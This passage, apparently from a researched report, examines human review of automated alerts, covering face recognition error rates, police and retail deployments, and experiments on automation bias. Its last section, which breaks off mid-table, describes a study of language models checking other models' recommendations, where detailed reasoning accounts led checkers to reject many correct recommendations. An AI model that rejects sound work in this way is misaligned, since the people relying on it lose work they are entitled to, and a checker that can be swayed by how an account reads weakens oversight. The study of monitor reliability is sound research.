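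The chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua also reports an experiment with a slower task. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes could leak or break. Warnings told them which had happened, and were right 100, 90 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the student. There were far more accidents when only the student could act than when the computer could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant. But false shutdowns became more common as the warnings became less reliable, and Inagaki concluded that people should stay in control to prevent them. Students limited the loss of water better when faults were small, especially with reliable warnings, while shared authority worked better when faults were severe. This fits the review inequality, since delay does little harm with a small leak and a great deal with a broken pipe.

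### Final authority

Billings and Woods, two researchers on automation, held that a human must always remain the final authority over it. One practical reason is that hardware and software fail and computers receive bad data. Another is that if the computer is allowed to take control without being told to, operators have to keep watching it on top of their other work.

Inagaki considers the principle reasonable but denies that it always holds. He cites Rouse's observation that people have the least attention to spare for instructing an aid when they most need its help. A pilot with one second left cannot also consider whether to hand over the decision. Inagaki thinks that general argument will never settle the matter and that designers need models, simulations and experiments. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability to argue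 for letting the machine take over by itself, and they call the correctness of the principle "context dependent".

The reply is convincing for the last stretch before V1, where the computer does at least as well as the pilot whatever the exact losses are. It is weaker for the stretch before that, where the model gives no fixed ranking. Inagaki's listed assumptions allow for a false alert and a mistaken pilot, but not for a computer that has the wrong speed. A lower expected loss also doesn't determine who should answer for an accident. Someone who defends final human authority could add that people exercised it when they wrote the computer's rule, which may be true, but the pilot on the runway still doesn't have that authority.

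Quantitative methods may not give a single answer either. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. Veto mode gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, but the operators' mental load was lowest when the system acted first and informed them afterwards.

### Inputs that are rarely known

Few owners could put measured numbers into the review inequality. Inagaki quotes Sheridan making a similar complaint about the traditional lists of what people and machines each do better. Sheridan says that using the lists requires data specific to the context, which are "mostly unavailable".

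The share of false alarms that the reviewer lets through is the easiest to measure, because false alarms are plentiful. The share of true alerts that the reviewer dismisses is much harder to measure, because there may be very few true alerts, and a dismissed one is discovered only if the threat later becomes apparent. At a site with one true alert a year, a guard who dismisses 2 percent of them would make an average of 0.4 such mistakes in twenty years, and one who dismisses 20 percent would make four. Twenty years of records would barely be enough to distinguish the two guards. Test alerts can supply more cases, though a guard who suspects a test may look more carefully. Measuring the loss from delay would require knowing what would have happened if the response had come ten seconds earlier.

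The inputs also affect one another, since a reviewer in a hurry makes more mistakes. Suppose the guard at the gate cuts the review from 20 seconds to 10 and, as a result, dismisses 20 percent of true alerts instead of 2 percent. The average loss per true alert falls only from about 34 units to 33.

An owner who doesn't know a number can still work out what value would change the decision. With the turnstile at its current threshold, a ten-second review is better than the automatic lock unless the guard dismisses more than about 40 percent of true alerts. Most owners could probably rule that out with a few tests. If the review takes 25 seconds, the limit drops to about 15 percent, and owners would need many more tests to be sure the guard stays below it.

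## Measured error rates of face recognition at gates and on watchlists

Face recognition is one of the few kinds of alert system whose error rates outsiders can look up. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of algorithms and publishes the results, and some police forces publish the number of alerts for each day they deploy cameras. These figures are some of the inputs to the formulas for thresholds and reviewers. The formulas also require the share of wanted people who walk past a camera unnoticed, which almost nobody measures.

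### One photograph or a whole list

A passport gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph. To catch people using someone else's passport, it raises an alert when the two faces are too different. Its usual error is to refuse the rightful holder, who then goes to an officer. A watchlist camera raises an alert when a face is too similar to any photograph on the list, so its false alarms are typically set off by people who look like someone on the list.

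Engineers use the same two error rates for gates and watchlists. The false match rate is the share of comparisons of two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. At a passport gate, a false non-match is a false alarm, and a false match is a miss, because an impostor gets through. On a watchlist, these are reversed. A claim that a system is "99.9 percent accurate" therefore means little unless the seller says which error it refers to and what the camera is for.

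The number of comparisons matters too. If the false match rate is f and the list holds N photographs, a passer-by who isn't on the list sets off an alert with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f while the result is small. The table assumes a false match rate of one in a million, the usual setting in NIST's one-to-one tests.

| Photographs on the list | Chance of a false alert per passer-by | False alerts per 10,000 passers-by | False alerts per 100,000 passers-by |
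|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 420 | 0.04% | 4 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 1.8% | 178 | 1,780 |
| 42,000 | 4.1% | 411 | 4,110 |

A setting that suits a passport gate would overwhelm the operator of a long watchlist with false alerts. With 18,000 photographs on the list, keeping to one false alert per 10,000 passers-by requires a false match rate of about one in 180 million. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they aren't, because the same lookalikes tend to set off false alerts each time they pass.

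### How NIST sets the threshold

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps secret from them. A one-to-one test has three steps:

1. The software compares a very large number of pairs of different people and gives each pair a similarity score.
2. NIST finds the score that only one in a million of these pairs reaches, and makes it the threshold.
3. The software compares pairs of photographs of the same person. The share that falls below the threshold is the false non-match rate.

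The second step is called "fixing" the false match rate. Without it, nobody could compare two products, because each scores faces on its own scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, illustrates this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gives the pair a score of 6,803.72 and another gives it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high on the same algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 gives the pair 2,521, which is a weak match because nearly half of all pairs of strangers would score at least that high on it.

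A system's owner can choose a threshold by deciding what rate of false matches is tolerable and finding the score that produces it. Grother describes the threshold as the owner's way of carrying out a policy.

In a one-to-many test, NIST fixes the false alarm rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery (the stored photographs) that return anyone. It then counts how often a search for someone in the gallery fails to return that person with a score above the threshold. Police investigators often search without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however low their scores. Grother points out that if the person isn't in the database, the false alarm rate of such a search is 100 percent.

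### Boarding a simulated flight

NIST's airport study shows how error rates change with the length of the list. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated an airport where passengers board by showing their faces instead of a boarding pass. They created 567 flights, each with a gallery of 420 travellers photographed on entering the United States, and searched these galleries with about 133,000 photographs taken on departure. They then repeated the test with galleries of 42,000, as at a central security checkpoint. In both cases they set the threshold so that one in 3,333 people not in the gallery (0.03 percent) would match someone in it.

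The results below are the shares of travellers whom the software failed to match, with one stored photograph per traveller.

| Algorithm | Submitted | Not matched, gallery of 420 | Not matched, gallery of 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| CloudWalk-HR-000 | February 2021 | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| NEC-003 | October 2018 | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Neurotechnology-007 | October 2019 | 2.02% | 31.93% |
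| NEC-000 | June 2018 | 18.85% | 91.97% |

The larger gallery raises the share of unmatched travellers because the false positive rate is held fixed. Each search compares the traveller with a hundred times as many faces, so the match threshold has to rise to keep lookalikes out. By the approximation above, the software is allowed one false match in about 1.4 million comparisons with the small gallery but only one in 140 million with the large one. Some rightful travellers then score below the threshold. The increase in misses is small for a good algorithm but large enough to make a poor one useless.

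When Grother and colleagues stored an average of six earlier photographs of each traveller instead of one, the best algorithm's failure rate also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02 percent. An airport could get this improvement without changing the threshold.

A false positive rate of 0.03 percent is one in 3,333, which at 420 passengers per flight gives an estimate of one mismatch in about eight flights. That estimate would be right only if everyone who approached the gate belonged on another plane. Nearly everyone at a gate is booked on the flight, so the system should let the wrong person board far less often. Nearly everyone who passes a watchlist camera is not on the list, so the same rate there would produce 30 false alerts for every 100,000 people.

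### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2021 figures are out of date. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, more than 350 algorithms had entered the one-to-one test by March 2026. Iris ID, a new entrant, ranked 112th at matching border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08 percent at a false match rate of one in a million. If a border used it under the same conditions, about 108 of every 10,000 rightful passport holders would have to see an officer, and a random impostor would have a one in a million chance of getting through.

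The type of photograph affects error rates, and NIST reports results for each type separately. According to ROC (2025), an American vendor, one border test compares visa application photographs with pictures taken live at the border. Another compares live border pictures with earlier border pictures, which are usually worse than visa photographs. A buyer needs the result for the type of photograph its own system will hold.

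IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest scenarios for one-to-many search, including a search of 12 million police mugshots, and made more than 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in the visa and border test. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither the ranking nor the improvement is an error rate. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* put Idemia's result with 12 million mugshots at 99.88 percent correct. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page by another vendor, gives the same best miss rate, 0.12 percent, at a setting where 0.3 percent of searches for people not in the gallery wrongly returned a match. If 20,000 people who were not in the gallery walked down a street in a day, that rate would produce 60 false alerts.

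According to Grother, face recognition has become accurate enough that a search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the new picture is free of manipulation and has only limited faults. He adds further caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. A system's owner can check these conditions, but many of the pictures taken by a camera in a lobby or on a street will not meet them.

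Age is one condition that an owner can't control. Grother reports a search of 1.6 million border photographs with an algorithm Clearview AI submitted in 2024. When the stored picture showed a child in the early teens and the search picture was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of females and 22.3 percent of males. It did best with people who were 30 to 60 in the stored picture. Some rival algorithms did much better with teenagers.

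### One threshold, unequal error rates

A single threshold doesn't give everyone the same chance of a false match. Grother reports one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold that should give a false match rate of about one in 33,000. The measured rate was one in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, about one in 3,700 for two born in India, one in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam and one in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. False matches between a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana were very rare.

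The differences between demographic groups can be larger in a one-to-many search. In another of Grother's examples, the threshold was meant to let one search in 500 return a wrong person. The actual rate was one in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

Grother and colleagues found in 2021 that differences by sex and race were insignificant for the more accurate algorithms, but this finding mainly concerned failures to recognise the right person. They also reported more false positives for women and for people of certain nationalities, often East Asian. Both findings can be true of the same product. A false positive lets an impostor through at a passport gate and gets a stranger stopped when the system is checking a watchlist.

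Because false matches occur mostly within a group, who gets falsely flagged depends on who is on the watchlist as well as on who walks past. If most of the people on a list come from one region, innocent passers-by from that region will account for most of the false alerts, even with an algorithm that treats all groups alike. The system's owner can raise the threshold until the worst-affected group has a tolerable rate, but the system will then miss more wanted people of every group. Choosing a better algorithm lowers that group's rate while missing fewer wanted people. IDEMIA Public Security says its latest entry is in the top tier for fairness in false positives, and Grother and colleagues also found some algorithms considerably better than others in this respect.

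### Police cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police sets up cameras on a street for a few hours, compares passers-by with a watchlist, and has officers nearby who can stop people. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives figures for each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The threshold for an alert was 0.64 every time, and the watchlist held between about 15,000 and 19,000 entries. The rows add up to 295 deployments, roughly 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts, 17 of which the force confirmed as false.

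About one face in 1,600 raised an alert, and about one in 270,000 raised an alert that was confirmed as false. The highest false alert rate in a single deployment was one in 3,500 faces, in Cricklewood on 3 August. Both false alert rates are below the limit of one in 1,000 in the national police guidance, and the overall rate is about 270 times lower than that limit. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was above 99 percent. The force lists about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed, and if all of them were false, precision would still be nearly 98 percent.

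The number of faces is an estimate, the police themselves decide which alerts were true, and the table contains mistakes, including a false alert rate that is a hundred times too low. These problems are unlikely to change the main result, which is that a mature system on a London street can produce alerts that are nearly always right, unlike the invented gate with its precision of 1.8 percent.

The difference is partly due to an extremely strict threshold. With some 18,000 entries on the watchlist, 17 false alerts among 4.65 million faces is a rate of one in about five billion comparisons, if the software compared every face with every entry. At a rate of one in a million comparisons, the same crowds would have produced about 83,000 false alerts. The other reason is that wanted people are not very rare in the places the police choose. The cameras at Lewisham's clock tower gave 15 alerts among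 7,158 faces on 13 May, and those at Piccadilly Circus gave seven among 45,804 on 7 April.

A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. At four sites on 30 and 31 August, the cameras produced 221 alerts, only one of which was confirmed as false. Officers made 129 arrests and took no action in 76 cases. Those 76 may include people who had already dealt with the matter that put them on the list, so officers can still stop someone for little purpose when the match is correct.

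The false alert rate has been fairly stable. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year, or roughly one in 250,000. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six, and arrested none.

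Eight of those ten false alerts concerned people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of Black people among those at risk of a false alert, which the alerts alone don't show. If that share was a half, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If it was a quarter, the figure would be about one time in 2,400. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a bias but can be enough to give grounds for suspecting one.

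### Other forces, other denominators

Sussex Police reported 100 percent accuracy after its cameras scanned 180,000 faces and gave 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system with London's error rate would have about an even chance of scanning that many faces without a false alert, so the result doesn't show that Sussex has better equipment. It also doesn't show that the cameras caught everyone on the watchlist.

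Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The group calls the trial a failure. Precision was zero, but the false alert rate was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's. At the rate of alerts per face on London's streets, the stations would have had around 200 alerts. A much shorter watchlist or cameras that missed people could explain the gap, but it isn't possible to tell which from the counts.

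The error rate in a New Zealand supermarket trial depends heavily on whether one divides by scans or by alerts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* covers 25 shops between February and September 2024. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans and gave 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. The 534 unconfirmed alerts amount to one in about 420,000 scans, which looks better than London's rate. But the cameras scanned many people repeatedly, making about 42,000 scans per shop per day, surely many times the number of customers. If the unconfirmed alerts were all false, precision was about 69 percent, far below London's.

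Even fewer people were harmed. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of these people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. Staff wrongly removed a woman from a shop in Rotorua, and she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Staff evidently discarded most of the doubtful alerts before approaching a customer, although some of the nine may have been counted as "confirmed" matches, since the person who confirms a match can also be wrong.

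Less public data is available on passport gates. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, registers the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU who come for short stays. On later visits, a border post can compare the traveller with the stored record. If that check fails or no record is found, the system can search all the stored records, making very many comparisons instead of one. The useful figures would be the number of rightful travellers whom the face check refused, the number of attempts, and how long an officer took to clear each person. Totals of border crossings and refused entries don't provide this information. Officers decide whether to refuse entry, often because of documents or the length of a stay, whereas most travellers whom a gate fails to recognise are admitted a few minutes later.

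### Why the field differs from the test

NIST tests algorithms on photographs that have already been taken, but a camera at a gate may fail to take one. When Grother visited five American airports in June 2019 to watch passengers board, some cameras didn't trigger, and others did so only after the traveller had stepped away and come back. Airline staff sent some people to the manual check because they had trouble with the camera, or to speed up the queue. Other travellers had no usable photograph in the gallery, or had changed their names since booking. The algorithm's error rate includes none of these problems, though they all feel like failures of face recognition to the passenger.

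He also saw false matches that the standard rates don't capture well. The system sometimes matched airline staff standing near the gate with passengers. It also sometimes matched a passenger to someone else on the same flight. When that other passenger arrived, the system could raise a false alarm and refuse them as already boarded.

Poor pictures increase both missed matches and false matches. Grother shows that false matches rise when the head turns, and that a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can give a high score against a stranger. With poor pictures, a threshold that NIST calibrated on decent photographs no longer gives the false match rate that the owner chose. Grother and colleagues say the usual practice is to start with the vendor's recommended threshold and refine it with tests or logs from the working system. They call this imprecise because the result depends on image quality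 and on who the travellers are.

People also behave differently in the field. An impostor will look for a passport whose owner resembles him, so the one-in-a-million figure for random strangers doesn't apply to him. The software also fails to tell identical twins apart. Not all the differences make field results worse. A traveller whom the gate fails to recognise can usually try again, and a video camera takes several pictures of each passer-by, which gives the software more chances to find the right person but also more chances to pick a wrong one.

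The installed product may differ from the one tested. The algorithms NIST tests are often prototypes, and an airport or a shop may keep using an algorithm for years after its developer has replaced it. In the airport study, the newest algorithms made about a tenth as many errors as a 2018 entry from the company that supplied the US system.

### Misses leave no record

NIST can count misses because it knows who is in every picture, but on a street nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past. The Metropolitan Police's table has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests but none for misses, so it is consistent with very different miss rates. If the cameras detect nine in ten of the listed people who pass, as in the worked example in the police guidance, the 2026 deployments missed about 320 of them. If the cameras detect only half, the deployments missed nearly 2,900.

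A police force could measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras at known times. This is much easier than waiting for a missed suspect to turn up on other footage, but volunteers who know about the cameras may not move like people with a reason to avoid them.

At passport gates, staff meet every rightful traveller whom the gate refuses, but an impostor whom it accepts walks through unnoticed. On watchlists, a false match is the visible error and a missed person goes unnoticed. In both settings, the error that leaves a record is the one that stops somebody, so false alarms are easier to study and criticise. A very low false alert rate therefore can't show that the threshold is well chosen. London's threshold of 0.64 clearly produces few false alerts, but without the miss rate, nobody outside the force can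 tell whether a slightly lower one would have found hundreds more wanted people with only a handful of extra false alerts.

### Wrongful arrests

The most serious documented harm has come from investigations rather than from gates or live cameras. Police search a large database of photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would match about 12 strangers. Without a threshold, or minimum similarity score, the software returns its closest candidates even if the suspect isn't in the database. A threshold protects people only if investigators don't lower it. In Grother's example, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and a second search at 42 returns two "leads".

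Counts of wrongful arrests resulting from face recognition in the United States differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases by March 2026. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* counted ten by August 2025, all but one involving Black people. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a higher figure. The lists presumably use different criteria. All are minimums, because police often don't have to disclose that they used the technology. New York's police deny having made false arrests based on face recognition, but public defenders there cite a man who spent a month in detention in 2022 before his case was dismissed.

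Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts because the number of searches across the country is unknown. The cases show how a weak match can lead to an arrest. In several of them, police put the software's candidate straight into a photo line-up. The software had picked that person out of a huge database for looking like the suspect, and the other people in the line-up resembled the suspect less. A witness who then chose the candidate added hardly any independent evidence, though police saw the choice as confirmation. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, describes police who failed to check alibis or other evidence.

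These arrests happened even though a person made every decision. The software did not lock doors or send patrols, and there was usually time for a proper check. Experiments on how well people judge a suggested match help to explain why the human step fails. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested three people, including Robert Williams. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the rules became stricter after a settlement in 2024, and that there were 91 percent fewer searches than in 2023. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, and perhaps also fewer solved crimes, though that loss is again hard to count.

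### The Rite Aid case

In a complaint of December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies, had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the system raised a live alert, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The Commission counted thousands of false matches. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

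Many of the photographs on Rite Aid's watchlist were of poor quality, taken from security cameras or employees' phones. Over five days, a single photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. No one could have visited that many shops in that time. False matches were more common in neighbourhoods where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked false matches afterwards. The company disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that bans it from using face recognition for security for five years.

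Face recognition produced 17 confirmed false alerts in more than nine months on London's streets and, by the Commission's account, thousands in American pharmacies. The London police used a strict threshold and recorded the result of each alert. At Rite Aid, one photograph set off alerts in 130 shops, and another alert from it could still send an employee after a customer because nobody was keeping a count that would have revealed the problem.

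## Experiments on people who review alerts

The guard in the invented gate example let through a tenth of the false alarms and dismissed 2 percent of the true alerts. Psychologists have measured how accurately real people judge alarms or pairs of faces when the experimenters know the correct answers. In most of the face experiments, people make far more mistakes than that guard.

### Alarms that are often false

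The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to stop responding to an alarm that has often been false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (*Human Factors*, 2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting because an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work because it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance.

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, describes how compliance falls when some alarms are false. Volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and most responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. Someone who can't tell which alarms are true makes more mistakes by matching than by always giving the likelier answer, which is to respond if most alarms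 are true and to ignore them if most are false. If three alarms in four are true, matching is right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while always responding is right 75 percent of the time. This comparison treats missing a real threat and responding to a false alarm as equally bad. At the invented gate, where only 1.8 percent of alerts are true but a miss is far worse than a false alarm, a guard who matched blindly would make few mistakes but dismiss about 98 percent of the real threats.

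Compliance is trusting an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is trusting its silence. In theory the two should be independent, because compliance should depend on the alarm's precision and reliance on how often it misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with people who had to track a target while watching a system for faults, with an imperfect aid to detect the faults. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, and overall performance suffered more from an aid prone to false alarms than from one prone to misses. A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses may therefore lose more than the cost formula shows, because people also stop trusting the system when it is silent and spend time checking for themselves.

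*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study how working air traffic controllers responded to 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

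That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the software, so they can judge the danger without the alarm. A guard who looks up only when the screen flashes has no independent view. The study also compared facilities that may have differed in other ways, and its results, from a false alert rate of 47 percent, may not hold where nearly all alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports on a system in West African airspace where experts classified 313 of 315 such alerts over eleven months as false. One cause was that the system combined position data from misaligned sensors.

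### Automation bias

People can also trust a system too readily, letting an automated aid replace their own checking. This tendency is called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. In an alert system, following a wrong recommendation means confirming a false alarm.

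The cry-wolf effect makes people dismiss true alerts, and automation bias makes them confirm false ones. Which one an owner should worry about presumably depends on precision. At the invented gate, almost every alert a guard checks is false, so the guard will learn to dismiss them. More than 99 percent of the Metropolitan Police's alerts are right, so its officers have little reason to doubt them.

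In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. But in an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people made fewer errors from automation bias if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What an employer holds reviewers accountable for probably matters, since a guard who has to answer only for long queues has a reason to accept the screen's result quickly.

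### Checking faces

People can usually tell whether two photographs show the same person if they know the face, but they are much less reliable with strangers, and practice at work doesn't seem to help. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. In further tests they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but neither their years in the job nor their training explained why.

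Reviewing the output of face recognition software is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reproduced a check for passport fraud. The software compares an applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returns the eight most similar faces. An officer looks for the applicant among them, because a match under another name suggests fraud. In half of the test lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

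| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A person who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50 percent without catching anyone. The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work, yet they did no better than untrained people. The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding strangers who resemble the applicant. It searches an enormous collection, and the reviewer sees only the faces it couldn't easily rule out. A guard who checks watchlist alerts has the same problem, since every false alarm comes from a lookalike.

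The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else, but they chose the wrong face much less often. If the same held for watchlist alerts, replacing guards with examiners would reduce the number of strangers misidentified without catching more wanted people. However, the experiment included only seven examiners and can't show whether their skill came from training, talent or working together. White and colleagues note that some recommended training methods don't improve accuracy, but that telling people whether each answer was right does, as does deciding in groups. They also recommend using a test to choose staff, because the passport staff's individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent and were unrelated to length of service.

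### A verdict on the screen

Reviewers usually know what the software has decided before they decide themselves. Fysh and Bindemann studied the effect in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) by showing volunteers pairs of faces with an on-screen label that was sometimes wrong. Correct labels made people more accurate and incorrect ones made them less accurate, even though they had been told to ignore the labels. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

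Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with signal detection theory. If labels distracted people, the two humps (scores for same-person pairs and for different-person pairs) should move closer together. If labels just made people readier to say "same" or "different", only the threshold should move. The researchers analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who each rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, which the instructions attributed to either a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the label "same person" and the other half saw "different people", regardless of which was true.

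| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The distance between the humps stayed at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations, with no clear difference between the groups, but the threshold moved in the direction of the label. The shift could be enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a human, although volunteers in the human group were more likely to say that they distrusted the source. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the verdict had a stronger influence when masks hid the lower half of the faces, so people seem to rely on it more when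 they can see less of a face.

A watchlist alert always carries the label "same person". If the guard at the invented gate did as well as the volunteers who saw that label, he would confirm 25 percent of the false alarms and dismiss 28 percent of the true alerts. Under the review inequality, his check would then be better than the automatic lock only if it took less than about 12 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the original guard. The figure is rough because the volunteers were untrained and the pairs were unusually hard, though false alerts from a good algorithm are also hard pairs.

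### Two, five or ten seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 American volunteers judge 78 pairs of faces, half of them matches, which disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Without a time limit, people typically take five or six seconds to decide. The volunteers first answered unaided, then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

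The verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. It helped most after two-second views, when people's own answers were least accurate. Final accuracy hardly depended on the time limit (77.6 percent at two seconds, 79.8 percent at ten). Volunteers reversed their first answer in 17.7 percent of two-second trials and 14.8 percent of ten-second trials.

Anyone who always copied the system would have scored 92.3 percent. The volunteers lost accuracy by overruling correct verdicts, and they rarely made up for it by catching wrong ones. In the 774 trials where the system was wrong, they switched from a correct first answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. Longer viewing may have helped a little. After wrong verdicts, accuracy fell by 31 percent of its original level in the ten-second trials and by about 45 percent in the shorter ones. But the difference wasn't statistically significant,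 and each volunteer saw only two system errors at each time limit.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that adding a person to an accurate system makes it more accurate. It doesn't show that a trained guard would do equally badly, because the volunteers had no professional experience and had to reconsider their answers from memory after the faces had disappeared. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, gave a similar pattern but no statistically significant effect of time pressure. Hua and colleagues also point to an arrangement that does better than either person or machine alone, in which each judges independently and a formula combines the two answers.

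### Language models as reviewers

Some organisations now use one language model to check another's work. The checking model often also receives an account of how the first model reached its answer, and one worry is that a thorough-sounding account will make it accept bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B.

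They wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either meets all of them or breaks exactly one, and a customer review that reveals the problem is always on display. The checking model accepts or rejects the recommendation, so a false alarm here is the rejection of a correct one. The researchers varied two things. One was the account of the assistant's checks:

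- no account
- a four-step summary
- a detailed account that goes through every requirement
- the detailed account plus a claim to have checked one requirement again, which is the broken one if the recommendation is bad

The other question was whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. With three repetitions, there were 4,560 judgements, of which the researchers could analyse 4,551. They generated the accounts from templates, so these were not records of real model behaviour.

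The models almost never accepted a bad recommendation, with or without an account, but the longer accounts made them reject more good ones. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the detailed account reduced misses (bad recommendations accepted) from 1.4 percent to zero and raised false alarms (good recommendations rejected) from 39 to 60 percent. At these rates, for 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed account would prevent 7 misses and add about 105 false alarms.

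| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
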